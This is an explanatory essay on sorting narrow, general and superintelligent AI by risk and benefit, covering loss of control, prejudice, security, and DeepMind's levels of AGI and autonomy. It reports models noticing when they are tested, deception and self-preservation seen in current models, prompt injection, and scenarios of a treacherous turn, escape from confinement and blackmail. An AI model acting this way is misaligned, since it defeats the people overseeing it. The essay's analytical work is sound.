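# Classifying narrow, general and superintelligent AI by risk and benefit

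## The three types of AI, the three risks and the table that joins them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do work for which people need intelligence, from filtering spam to proving theorems. Writers often sort it into narrow AI, general AI and superintelligent AI. Many then list the risks and benefits they expect from each type in a risk-benefit table, with types of AI as rows and risks and benefits as columns. The table is quick to read and can influence decisions about which systems to restrict, test or fund. Its reliability depends on what the headings mean and how its author filled in the cells.

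### The types and where their names come from

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks. A chess program that beats every human is still narrow. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people. Superintelligent AI (ASI) is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Published definitions share this outline but differ in details that affect the ratings in a table. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors, defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that such a system would be highly autonomous. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes ASI as better than people in virtually all domains and potentially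 able to set its own goals. It adds that ASI could emerge from AGI through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. If a system counts as superintelligent partly because it can set its own goals, a high rating for loss of control follows partly from the definition, before anyone has looked at evidence.

Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The term sounds like AGI but is weaker. It doesn't imply that a system performs those tasks as well as a person, so a chatbot can be general-purpose and still fall well short of AGI.

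The terms for types of AI developed piecemeal. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle separated "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. His distinction was about understanding, so a machine could outperform everyone at everything without proving strong AI in his sense. Later writers used "weak" to mean narrow and "strong" to mean human-level, and both Searle's meanings and the later ones remain in use.

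Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe machines that could replace humans in almost any industrial or military operation. The term had little effect until about 2002, when the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel adopted and popularized it. "Superintelligence" became common through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, which is about intellects that greatly outperform humans in virtually every domain of interest. The three familiar terms therefore come from separate arguments, and nobody designed them as a scale of risk.

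### Five systems, and what the strongest models can do now

Five real systems illustrate the range of cases the definitions must cover. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In an international blind test in 2020, its predictions rivalled laboratory measurements for many proteins.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that turns a defendant's criminal record and questionnaire answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Courts in several US states have consulted such scores when deciding bail and sentences.

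Knight Capital, a US trading firm, ran a program that automatically sent orders to the stock market. On August 1, 2012, after a botched software update, the program sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting it one piece at a time. If a request included a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic without further training, though it often made mistakes.

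Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, can work as a coding agent that plans and carries out software projects with little human direction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes tests in which the model worked for days on loosely defined engineering projects and coordinated hundreds of subagents, helper programs that each do part of the job.

AlphaFold, COMPAS and Knight Capital's program are narrow by any of these definitions. Knight's program followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so some people would not call it AI. GPT-3 and Fable 5.2 are harder to classify. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, but others dispute this.

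As of December 2026, the strongest public models do expert technical work when the results are easy to check, but they are weaker at work that requires judgement. Before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. Models can also operate ordinary software. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing programs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. However,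 METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR also had models design new evaluations of AI, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on their scoring guide. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

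### The three risks

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it, either temporarily or permanently. Bengio and colleagues define control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, so it can fail because nobody notices the behaviour or because those who notice cannot act in time. Knight Capital, for example, lost control of its program for about 45 minutes. A wrong answer alone is not a loss of control, since a biologist can discard a protein structure that AlphaFold mispredicts. Warnings of human extinction concern permanent loss of control, in which AI systems defeat every attempt to stop them, and some authors use the term only for that case.

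Prejudice means unfair differences in how a system treats or describes groups of people. The research literature mostly says "bias" or "discrimination", and both words have technical meanings that involve no unfairness. In statistics, bias is the gap between the average of an estimate and the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

Someone who reads that COMPAS has "low bias" and "good discrimination" learns little about whether it is fair, because both terms can have statistical meanings. If a risk score overstates one group's reoffending rate by ten percentage points and understates that of an equally large group by ten, its statistical bias across the whole population is zero, yet people in the overrated group face harsher decisions. A score that overstates everyone's risk by five points is statistically biased but makes the same error for both groups. "Discrimination" can mean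 a score's ability to rank people who go on to reoffend above people who do not, which is desirable in a risk score.

A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system misbehave, leak data or serve an attacker. In prompt injection, the standard example of an attack, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user.

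Using an AI system to attack someone else is misuse rather than a vulnerability, because the system works as the attacker wishes. Bengio and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that attackers used one of its models for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. Such attacks are little evidence of how easily an outsider could hijack the model. One incident can involve both misuse and a vulnerability. If a user tricks a model past its safeguards and gets help with a break-in, the weak safeguard is the vulnerability and the break-in is the misuse. Flaws in an AI system are also distinct from the flaws it finds in other software. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, but a model that is good at finding them may itself be well or badly protected.

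### Building the table

With three types, three risks and a column for benefits, the empty grid looks like this:

| Type | Loss of control | Prejudice | Security vulnerabilities | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | | | | |
| General AI (AGI) | | | | |
| Superintelligent AI (ASI) | | | | |

The table has a row for each type of AI. Its rows could instead list individual systems, but then it matters what counts as one system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines models with other parts such as content filters. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two systems built on the same model. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and is open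 only to authorized organizations. A single row for the model would hide that difference, and a row for a whole type hides even more. AlphaFold, COMPAS and Knight Capital's program are all in the narrow row, so the table's author has to decide whether a cell describes the worst of them, the most common or some average.

Loss of control, prejudice and security vulnerabilities are only some of the possible harms. Bengio and colleagues also discuss biological weapons, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to users, and at least one published list includes 24 AI risks. Because harms overlap, the table also needs a rule for where to put each incident, so that none is counted twice. For example, if an attacker takes over a coding agent by prompt injection and its operators cannot shut it down, the incident could go under security because of its cause or under loss of control because of its outcome.

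The next step is to set scales for likelihood and severity. A likelihood rating needs a stated period. A failure with a 1% chance of happening in any one year, independently of other years, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of happening at least once in ten years. If "low" means under 5% and "medium" means 5% to 25%, the same hazard is low in a one-year table and medium in a ten-year table. Severity needs a unit, such as deaths, money or the number of people affected, and a decision about whether to rate single events or totals. That decision matters for errors like a wrong COMPAS score, which harms one defendant each time but harms many when repeated across a court system, even though no single day looks like a disaster. Benefits need scales too, so that the last column contains estimates like the other three.

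The table's rows rest on different kinds of evidence. Narrow AI has a long record of incidents, including Knight Capital's loss, for which the date and dollar amount are known. For newer general-purpose models, much of the evidence comes from tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn of persistent gaps between test results and behaviour in real use. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test, and concluded that Apollo's own evaluations could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as people intend.

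Some good evidence is not available to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant to loss of control because faster development leaves people less time to find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so anyone who copies the estimate into a table cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

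The row for superintelligent AI has no incident record, because no current model is far better than people at nearly everything. Models still miss an employee's standard on ordinary office work, so the row's entries have to rest on argument, extrapolation and expert judgement. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which 38% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction at 10% or more. About two thirds nevertheless thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Those answers would support listing both serious risks and large benefits, but they concern "advanced AI", and the table's author still has to decide whether that means AGI, ASI or both.

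Last, the author attaches actions to the ratings. Bengio and colleagues describe risk thresholds, levels of risk that require a specific response such as added safeguards, and note that developers and regulators often define them by measurable indicators such as test results. A tier is a category that triggers set requirements in a law, proposal or company policy. Anthropic, for example, judged Fable 5.2 capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that someone could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. For most Claude applications, the company therefore sends flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Those rules depend on what the model can do in particular fields, so they work the same way whether Fable 5.2 counts as narrow or general.

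## The view that each type of AI has its own risks and benefits

Defenders of the three-row table think the kind of harm changes from one type of AI to the next. People cause most of the harm from narrow AI, through mistakes or misuse. General and superintelligent systems could cause harm while pursuing their own aims. That harm could also spread further, because a general system can act in many fields, and could become permanent if the system prevented people from switching it off. If this is right, systems of the same type need similar precautions, so it makes sense to give each type its own row.

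### The case for a row per type

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AGI, cites experts who think narrow AI is safer and much less likely to escape its guardrails, because its objectives are narrower and its setting is better defined. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the designer of a toaster or a nuclear reactor can list what might go wrong inside it and guard against each event. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its moves and could only expect them to lead towards a win, but every output was still a chess move. A general system would act in thousands of settings, some of which nobody had thought of, so its designers would have to specify safety in terms of the distant consequences of its actions, which Bostrom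 and Yudkowsky call a qualitatively different class of problem.

People's ability to undo the harm depends on whether they can still intervene. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, divides AI into the three usual types and splits AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people at a variety of cognitive tasks. Mid-stage AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself, and without regulation people might be unable to turn it off. In the last stage, AGI becomes a superintelligence beyond human control. Glenn warns that people may then be unable to restore reliable oversight. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems, and so learn from failure, but only one at the hardest case. Knight Capital lost a large amount of money to its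 runaway program, but other firms could study the failure and change their own procedures.

The scheme is also easy to teach. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a primer for public health workers, describes the three types as one of the most parsimonious classifications of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Clinical Pathology* introduces them to veterinarians in a few sentences. *Narrow artificial intelligence*, a University of Wolverhampton teaching page, pairs the advantages of narrow AI with concerns such as bias and data security, as the table's row for narrow AI does.

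Listing a type of AI that doesn't exist yet gives people a reason to prepare for it. According to Glenn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, complained that the panel has no working group on AGI and that its members worry much more about current harms. *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (Di Berardo, 2025) reports that a separate group of experts considered AGI for the former Assembly presidents. Glenn says this group recommended an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. Some campaigners want a treaty to distinguish between the types. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes a 2025 letter that proposed a UN convention with one section on narrow AI and another on general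 AI.

### The filled table

The grid below is a reconstruction of a common pattern, based on sources that each support only a few cells. The ratings only rank the types of AI within a column and are not based on probabilities.

| Type | Loss of control | Prejudice | Security vulnerabilities | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Low: operators can usually stop it | High: it learns from unequal records and already affects decisions about people | Medium: an attacker can disrupt or redirect one task | Moderate, and already here: better results on particular tasks |
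| General AI (AGI) | High: it acts in settings that nobody foresaw | Medium to high: it reaches more decisions, and the cause is harder to trace | High: an attacker gains a system that can do many tasks | Large: higher living standards, new knowledge, easier innovation |
| Superintelligent AI (ASI) | Very high: the loss could be permanent | Uncertain: much depends on its designers | Uncertain likelihood, extreme severity | Very large: fast progress in every science, protection from other dangers |

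The ratings for loss of control rise from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence because each type would be better than the last at acting without people and, if its aims differed from theirs, at resisting them. A narrow system has no aims beyond its task and no means of defending itself. Glenn supports the higher rating for AGI by citing deception and self-preservation that researchers have seen in current models. The argument for rating superintelligence highest is that people would be trying to outwit a system that understood their attempts better than they did.

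The risk of prejudice roughly follows the opposite pattern. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program for judging mortgage applications rejects Black applicants, even though it isn't told anyone's race. An auditor might find that the program relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods, or might find nothing if it is a complicated neural network. Defenders of the table rate narrow AI as high risk because such systems can do harm without being clever. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. However, he leaves much to its designers, who could build in an unfair goal, so "uncertain" is a fairer entry for superintelligence than "low".

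For security, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a scanner that looks for bombs in airline luggage. An attacker might discover a shape that, placed beside a pistol, makes the scanner miss it. The damage could be terrible, but it would come through only one task. Someone who hijacked a general system could turn it to many tasks, so its risk is rated higher. Superintelligence is the hardest to rate. Such a system might find and repair its own weaknesses, and then attackers would rarely succeed. But Yampolskiy points out that if malicious people can't take control of an AI, the rest of us can't either. A low rating for security risk could therefore come with a high one for loss of control.

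The evidence is strongest for the benefits of narrow AI. *A practical guide to the implementation of artificial intelligence in orthopaedic research* reports that narrow systems have consistently improved clinicians' performance at specific tasks, and it describes tests of their ability to find fractures in X-rays and predict the results of surgery. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the benefits of AGI as higher living standards across the world, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. The company, which has a commercial interest in building AGI, believes these benefits outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields, because the system would itself do research with superhuman efficiency.

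### Who causes a catastrophe at each level

The most detailed published classification similar to this table covers only catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the end of civilization. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sort several dozen scenarios into rows by how powerful the AI is and columns by whose agency causes the disaster. AI power tends to grow with time, so a scenario's row suggests how long people have to prepare. Its column suggests whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

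The original table's rows are narrow, young and mature AI. Young AI is somewhat more capable than most people, already improving itself and fighting for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth. The version below merges the original ten columns into three. One covers catastrophes that people cause by error, by terrorism or by knowingly accepting a small chance of disaster for profit. Another covers catastrophes that the AI causes because it has a bug, its goals conflict with human values, it misreads those values, or it faithfully serves malevolent people. The last covers races and conflicts among several parties, and cases with no agent, such as bad advice from a system that only answers questions.

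| Level and sublevel | People | The AI's faults or aims | Several agents, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: present-day systems | Accident in critical infrastructure; dangerous biotechnology; one group gains a decisive advantage | | Mass unemployment; help with other weapons of mass destruction |
| Narrow: "robotic brains" with some language and other skills | Wrong order to a robot army; swarms of killer drones; hasty use of untested AI | Ransomware that improves itself | An economy that doesn't need people; a super-addictive drug; other dangers go unchecked |
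| Young: human-level AI | | | Robots, or simulations without feelings, replace people |
| Young: "treacherous turn" against its creators | | It kills people to dominate the world, or blackmails them with a doomsday weapon | |
| Young: "jailed", still confined | | It stages a catastrophe in order to escape | |
| Young: "hidden" on the internet | | It uses human bodies as raw material | |
| Mature: a "singleton" that rules the Earth | | It halts; it pursues paperclips, or smiles in place of happiness; its makers built it to be evil | A cold war between two AIs; an AI that ignores humanity |
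| Mature: "galactic" AI | | It runs into philosophical problems about its own goals | Attack by an alien AI |

All six entries in the first column belong to narrow AI, and from the treacherous turn onwards most entries are in the second column. Defenders of the three-row table expect this pattern. The cells hold only iconic examples, though, so an empty cell doesn't mean Turchin and Denkenberger think nothing could go there. For example, a careless programmer could plainly be to blame for a young AI's goals.

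The rows for narrow AI are harder for those defenders to accept, because they list catastrophes too. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that a system can be dangerous if it is superhuman in just one harmful field. Their main example is a computer virus with enough narrow AI to write convincing phishing emails, look for software flaws and adapt itself to many kinds of machine. The damage would depend on how many machines it infected and what those machines could do. It would need to infect very few machines to do great damage if they controlled nuclear weapons. Nuclear early warning is another example. Computer errors have already raised false alarms, and it took quick human intervention, such as that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, to prevent a war.

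They don't claim that this is easy. They think a virus that affected one kind of system would probably not cause extinction, and that antivirus companies might keep up if such viruses appeared gradually. The danger is many viruses at once, or one that could reach almost every computer. They add that the methods proposed for controlling superintelligence would help little, because narrow AI depends mainly on people. This supports the idea that the types need different precautions, but it also weakens the idea that the harm from narrow AI stays small. A "low" in the narrow AI row can therefore describe only the usual case.

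Turchin and Denkenberger expect danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, and then to fall, rather than rise steadily with AI's power. A young AI would have to act quickly because its owners might switch it off and rivals might overtake it, and it wouldn't yet be capable enough to win without bloodshed. The two authors estimate the gap between rivals by assuming that about 100 teams build AGI within two years of one another, at even intervals. This puts 730 ÷ 100, or roughly seven days, between one AGI and the next. That may be too short for the first system to get decisively ahead, so several could improve themselves at once and come into conflict. The number of teams and the even spacing are both guesses, so the seven-day estimate is uncertain too.

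Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates mostly from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, and several now look out of date. About 10% of researchers in that survey expected human-level AI as early as 2023, and Turchin and Denkenberger thought robotic brains could appear as early as 2024. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061 and dated the singleton to 2100. Glenn now puts self-improving AGI two to five years away, and reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved his estimate for AGI from 2030 to 2028. Both forecasters have causes or products to promote, but 2061 is no longer a reasonable summary of expert opinion. The first stage of young AI, self-improvement with human help, may already have begun, if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

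The threats in the narrow AI rows are also closer now. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers' tests of general-purpose models no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that these models' cyber capabilities have increased significantly. Turchin and Denkenberger had expected such abilities to come from specialized programs.

### How the risks change from one type to the next

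*A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Challenges* (Saghiri, Vahidipour and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to listing separate risks for each type of AI. It collects 28 everyday problems from the literature, including security, fairness and controllability, and discusses them across narrow, general and superintelligent AI. It pays particular attention to human-level AI, which some of the researchers it cites distinguish from AGI, arguing that a machine modelled on people would inherit human limits.

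On security, they note that attackers can hack any software, including learning systems. They expect the problem to grow with human-level AI because a malicious human-level agent could attack faster than people could organize a defence. On fairness, they describe three remedies for narrow systems: correcting the data before training, adjusting the model afterwards, and making fairness a constraint during training. None of these shows what a human-level system should learn from, since history is full of unfair treatment and there may be no suitable dataset. They also expect systems to be harder to control the more autonomous they are.

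Saghiri and colleagues say that some challenges are likely to become more severe as AI develops, especially in general and superintelligent systems, and give controllability, predictability, security and safety as examples. They don't include fairness, although they say that every challenge may take on new dimensions. The survey therefore supports a rising trend in two of the three risk columns, but only weakly. Saghiri and colleagues found few papers that connect challenges with types of AI, so they looked for possible connections themselves, and only for some of the 28 challenges. They don't estimate likelihoods, so readers can't tell from the survey whether a loss of control is a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million event.

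Saghiri and colleagues argue that some problems of controlling one AI with another have no general solution because they have the same form as a problem Alan Turing studied in 1936. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. His theorem rules out a method that works for all possible programs, so developers might still verify one particular system that they had designed to be easy to check.

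Yampolskiy accepts this reply in theory but doubts that it will help. He observes that a leading AI conference attracts some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if each of those 100 were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would do 1,000 units of work to the others' 9,900, or about 9% of the total. He takes that as the most generous estimate of the chance that the first AGI will be safe by design. Conference attendance is a weak guide to that chance, because the most capable models now come from a few large companies with their own safety staff, and the influence of those staff matters more.

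Yampolskiy's wider argument is that control gets harder with each type. A program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable because someone can check its entire source code, while a superintelligence that keeps improving itself is the hardest to control. He illustrates the range between them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that the passenger needs exercise. Each step protects the passenger better from a foolish command but leaves the passenger less in charge. Yampolskiy expects people to have less control as more capable systems gain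 autonomy, and he draws this as a pair of curves, which are illustrative and not based on measurements.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that explicit control can never be complete. Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has ignored an order. The paradox shows that no system can follow every conceivable instruction. It applies to a simple voice assistant as much as to a superintelligence, so it can't establish that one type is harder to control than another. Any such ranking depends on the link between capability and autonomy, and that link depends on people's choices as well as on technology. Knight Capital's trading program, for example, had almost no intelligence but could send millions of orders without anyone's approval.

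### The five systems in the three rows

AlphaFold fits the narrow AI row well except for the benefits rating. It does one task, it is easy to stop, and a wrong prediction harms no one until a person acts on it. But "moderate" is too low a rating for the benefits of a tool that can help almost any biologist who studies proteins.

COMPAS is also narrow, and defenders of this view have systems like it in mind when they rate the risk of prejudice as high. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) list it as biased against Black defendants and class the failure as accidental and preventable only with great difficulty. They use "accidental" to mean that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, which is a generous judgment given that courts use the COMPAS score in sentencing.

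Knight Capital's program, if it counts as AI at all, belongs in the narrow row by breadth. Human error caused the loss, as the table suggests for narrow AI, but the "low" rating for loss of control doesn't fit, because the firm couldn't stop its own software in time. Scott and Yampolskiy include a similar case, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9%. They class its causes as partly accidental and partly malicious.

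GPT-3 fits poorly into the three-row table. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics* puts language models in the narrow row, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does the same, on the view that a model trained to continue text has a single task. But the primer also defines narrow AI as unable to generalize beyond its domain, and GPT-3's various tasks fall within one domain only if all of language counts as one. GPT-3 was also too unreliable to be AGI. The label "general-purpose AI", which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses for such models, suits it, but the table has no row for that category.

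Claude Fable 5.2 fits the table worst, and its row depends on which definition of AGI the table uses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reserves the term for systems that do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, so Fable 5.2, which falls short of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI, doesn't qualify. Glenn's early AGI only has to match people across diverse tasks, and he notes that some say such systems already exist. Numerical scores don't settle the matter either. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten cognitive domains that put GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, a 2025 model, 57%, with high scores in mathematics and low ones in long-term memory. Classifying Fable 5.2 as narrow would give it the same low rating for loss of control as AlphaFold, even though Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of subagents for days, while classifying it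 as general would credit it with benefits that Google DeepMind expects from systems that don't exist yet.

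## The view that breadth, skill and autonomy should be rated separately

Fable 5.2 is hard to place in the three-row table because the name of each type combines several properties. "Narrow" describes how many kinds of task a system can do, while "superintelligent" describes how well it does them. Neither term covers how much the system does without a person's approval, although the risk of losing control depends heavily on this. Systems often rate high on one of these properties and low on another. AlphaFold is highly skilled at a single task, GPT-3 could do many tasks but with much less skill, and Knight Capital's program had little breadth or skill but acted without anyone's approval.

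Some researchers rate generality, performance and autonomy separately and link risks to particular combinations of the three. They disagree about whether to add the ratings together. One influential scheme keeps them separate, while another uses the total to decide which rules a system must meet.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that rates breadth, skill and autonomy separately. In *Position*, they compared nine definitions of AGI and then drew up a grid of "Levels of AGI". They wrote the first version in 2023 and revised it in 2025. They wanted a definition to cover what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and to require skill as well as breadth. For example, a chatbot that can discuss any subject but often gets its facts wrong has breadth but lacks skill.

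The rows of the grid are levels of performance. From level 2 upwards, a system's level depends on how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A system at the 90th percentile does better than about 90% of those skilled adults. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

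| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive language | None |
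| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold; the chess program Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

A general system's level is the highest standard it meets on most tasks. If it writes code like an expert but does most other work like a beginner, it is still Emerging. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish a system's full mix of performance levels, partly because the order in which it acquires skills matters. Their example is a system that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns much ethics.

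The entries for general systems are out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks. The 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept these examples, even though a model like Fable 5.2 is no longer a beginner at mathematics.

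Newer models are harder to place because Morris and colleagues didn't supply a test. They left open which tasks should count and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the grid for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no fixed procedure for revising it. Google DeepMind has since published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of mental abilities such a test should cover. It also notes that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people, and the percentiles mean little without those.

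The two columns in the Google DeepMind grid are also crude, since they would put AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car in the same column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and offer a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaGo scores 1 because it plays a single game, the Waymo car scores 2 because driving involves a group of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 because it works across different fields.

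### Autonomy and its risks

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, according to how people and the AI share the work. For each level, they give example risks and the kind of AI likely to make that level practical.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely to become practical with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Not applicable | Those that already exist |
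| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and divide tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
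| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the job | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread loss of purpose; people no longer feeling exceptional |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Neither prejudice nor security vulnerabilities appear among these examples, so the scale helps mainly with the column for loss of control.

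Morris and colleagues also claim that reaching a new level can remove old risks. Expert AGI would probably bring job losses, but it would also make fewer of the mistakes that Emerging and Competent systems make. If they are right, some risk ratings should fall as AI improves. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A system that gets 5% of 1,000 tasks wrong makes 50 mistakes, while a better one that gets only 1% wrong makes 1,000 if people trust it with 100,000 tasks. The risk shrinks only if people don't use the improved system much more or check it much less.

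Their other main claim is that capability permits autonomy but does not require it. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will still need to practise, some people will drive for pleasure, and a person may have to take over when sensors fail. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and let it act only on request. This is an objection to any table that assigns a high risk of losing control to AGI as such, since the risk would also depend on how people used it.

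Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take this idea further and treat autonomy as a decision for the developer. They imagine an agent that helps a user research how Americans use generative AI, with the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user and agent divide the tasks between them. At level 3, the agent makes the plan and consults the user about its direction. At level 4, the user only approves certain steps, such as logging in to a website. At level 5, the user can watch the agent produce the whole report but can intervene only with an emergency off switch.

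One proposal is to issue certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To check a developer's claim, testers would first run the agent without help and then add more and more human involvement until it succeeded. This test would give the same level to an agent designed to ask for help and an agent that can't do the job without it, although only the first could become more autonomous with a change of settings.

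A framework from the oil company ExxonMobil avoids this problem by using two scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, start by rating what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its permitted autonomy. Reviewers then lower the permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable, or reject the application if no level is safe enough. An agent that changes code in a shared repository might get more autonomy than one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because people can undo a bad code change.

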